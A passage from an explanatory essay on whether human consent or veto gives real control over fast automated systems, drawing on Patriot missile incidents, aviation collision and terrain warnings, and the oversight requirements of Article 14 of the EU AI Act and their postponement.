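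Under FAA guidance quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond to a collision advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". Holding the crew responsible is easier to defend than holding a Patriot operator responsible, because the crew has a clear instruction to follow, while the operator has to discover within seconds that the computer is wrong.

Requiring human approval can also lead to deaths when people can't give it in time. After the F-18 shooting, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley thinks the decision took Patriot out of the fight. No more Iraqi missiles came, but if one had, the delay would have harmed the people in its path. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted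 Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, also accept that high automation with little human involvement can be beneficial when time is critical. They worry more about designers who unintentionally automate a person's decision when they only meant to support it.

The objection and the reply are compatible, because one is about blame and the other is about which default does less harm. A system can act automatically without anyone pretending that the person at the screen made the decision. Inagaki suggests that people could approve certain emergency actions in advance. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground warning by pulling up at full thrust. They forgot that the speed brakes were still out, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Pilots would almost never want full thrust and speed brakes together, so they could approve beforehand that the aircraft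 retract the brakes itself.

Approving the rule beforehand gives people hours or months to check it, instead of seconds to check one case. It also makes them responsible for the rule. But they can check it only against situations they foresee. For example, the Army set Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles in advance, and a friendly aircraft coming in to land matched them.

A veto gives people real control only if they have time to use it, which can be tested by measuring how many could respond within the window. If response times follow the curve used earlier for drivers, with a median of 4 seconds, about 67% of people would finish in a 5-second window and 8% in a 2-second one. A manufacturer that offers 2 seconds has in practice built a level 7 system, even if the manual calls it something else, and should not rely on the operator to catch its errors. A rule requiring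 human consent can give people just as little real control, as in the 20-second target reviews that Israeli officers described.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

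- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. It sets no minimum time for checking, and it generally doesn't specify whether people must consent to an action or only be able to veto it. A stop button that nobody could press in time might appear to satisfy the requirement that people can stop the system, but a regulator could reasonably argue that such oversight is not effective. The FDA's guidance on clinical software leaves the same gap.

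The clearest exception concerns systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. This consent rule requires two approvals but, again, sets no minimum time. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in police, border, migration and asylum work.

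Article 14 would not apply directly to most of the machines in this section. The AI Act excludes military systems, and aircraft and road vehicles come under separate EU safety laws. The Act does cover software that ranks emergency calls or emergency patients by priority, where a person may have only seconds to question a ranking.

These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). High-risk uses that the Act lists, including emergency triage, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI used as a safety component in products under EU safety law has until 2 August 2028.
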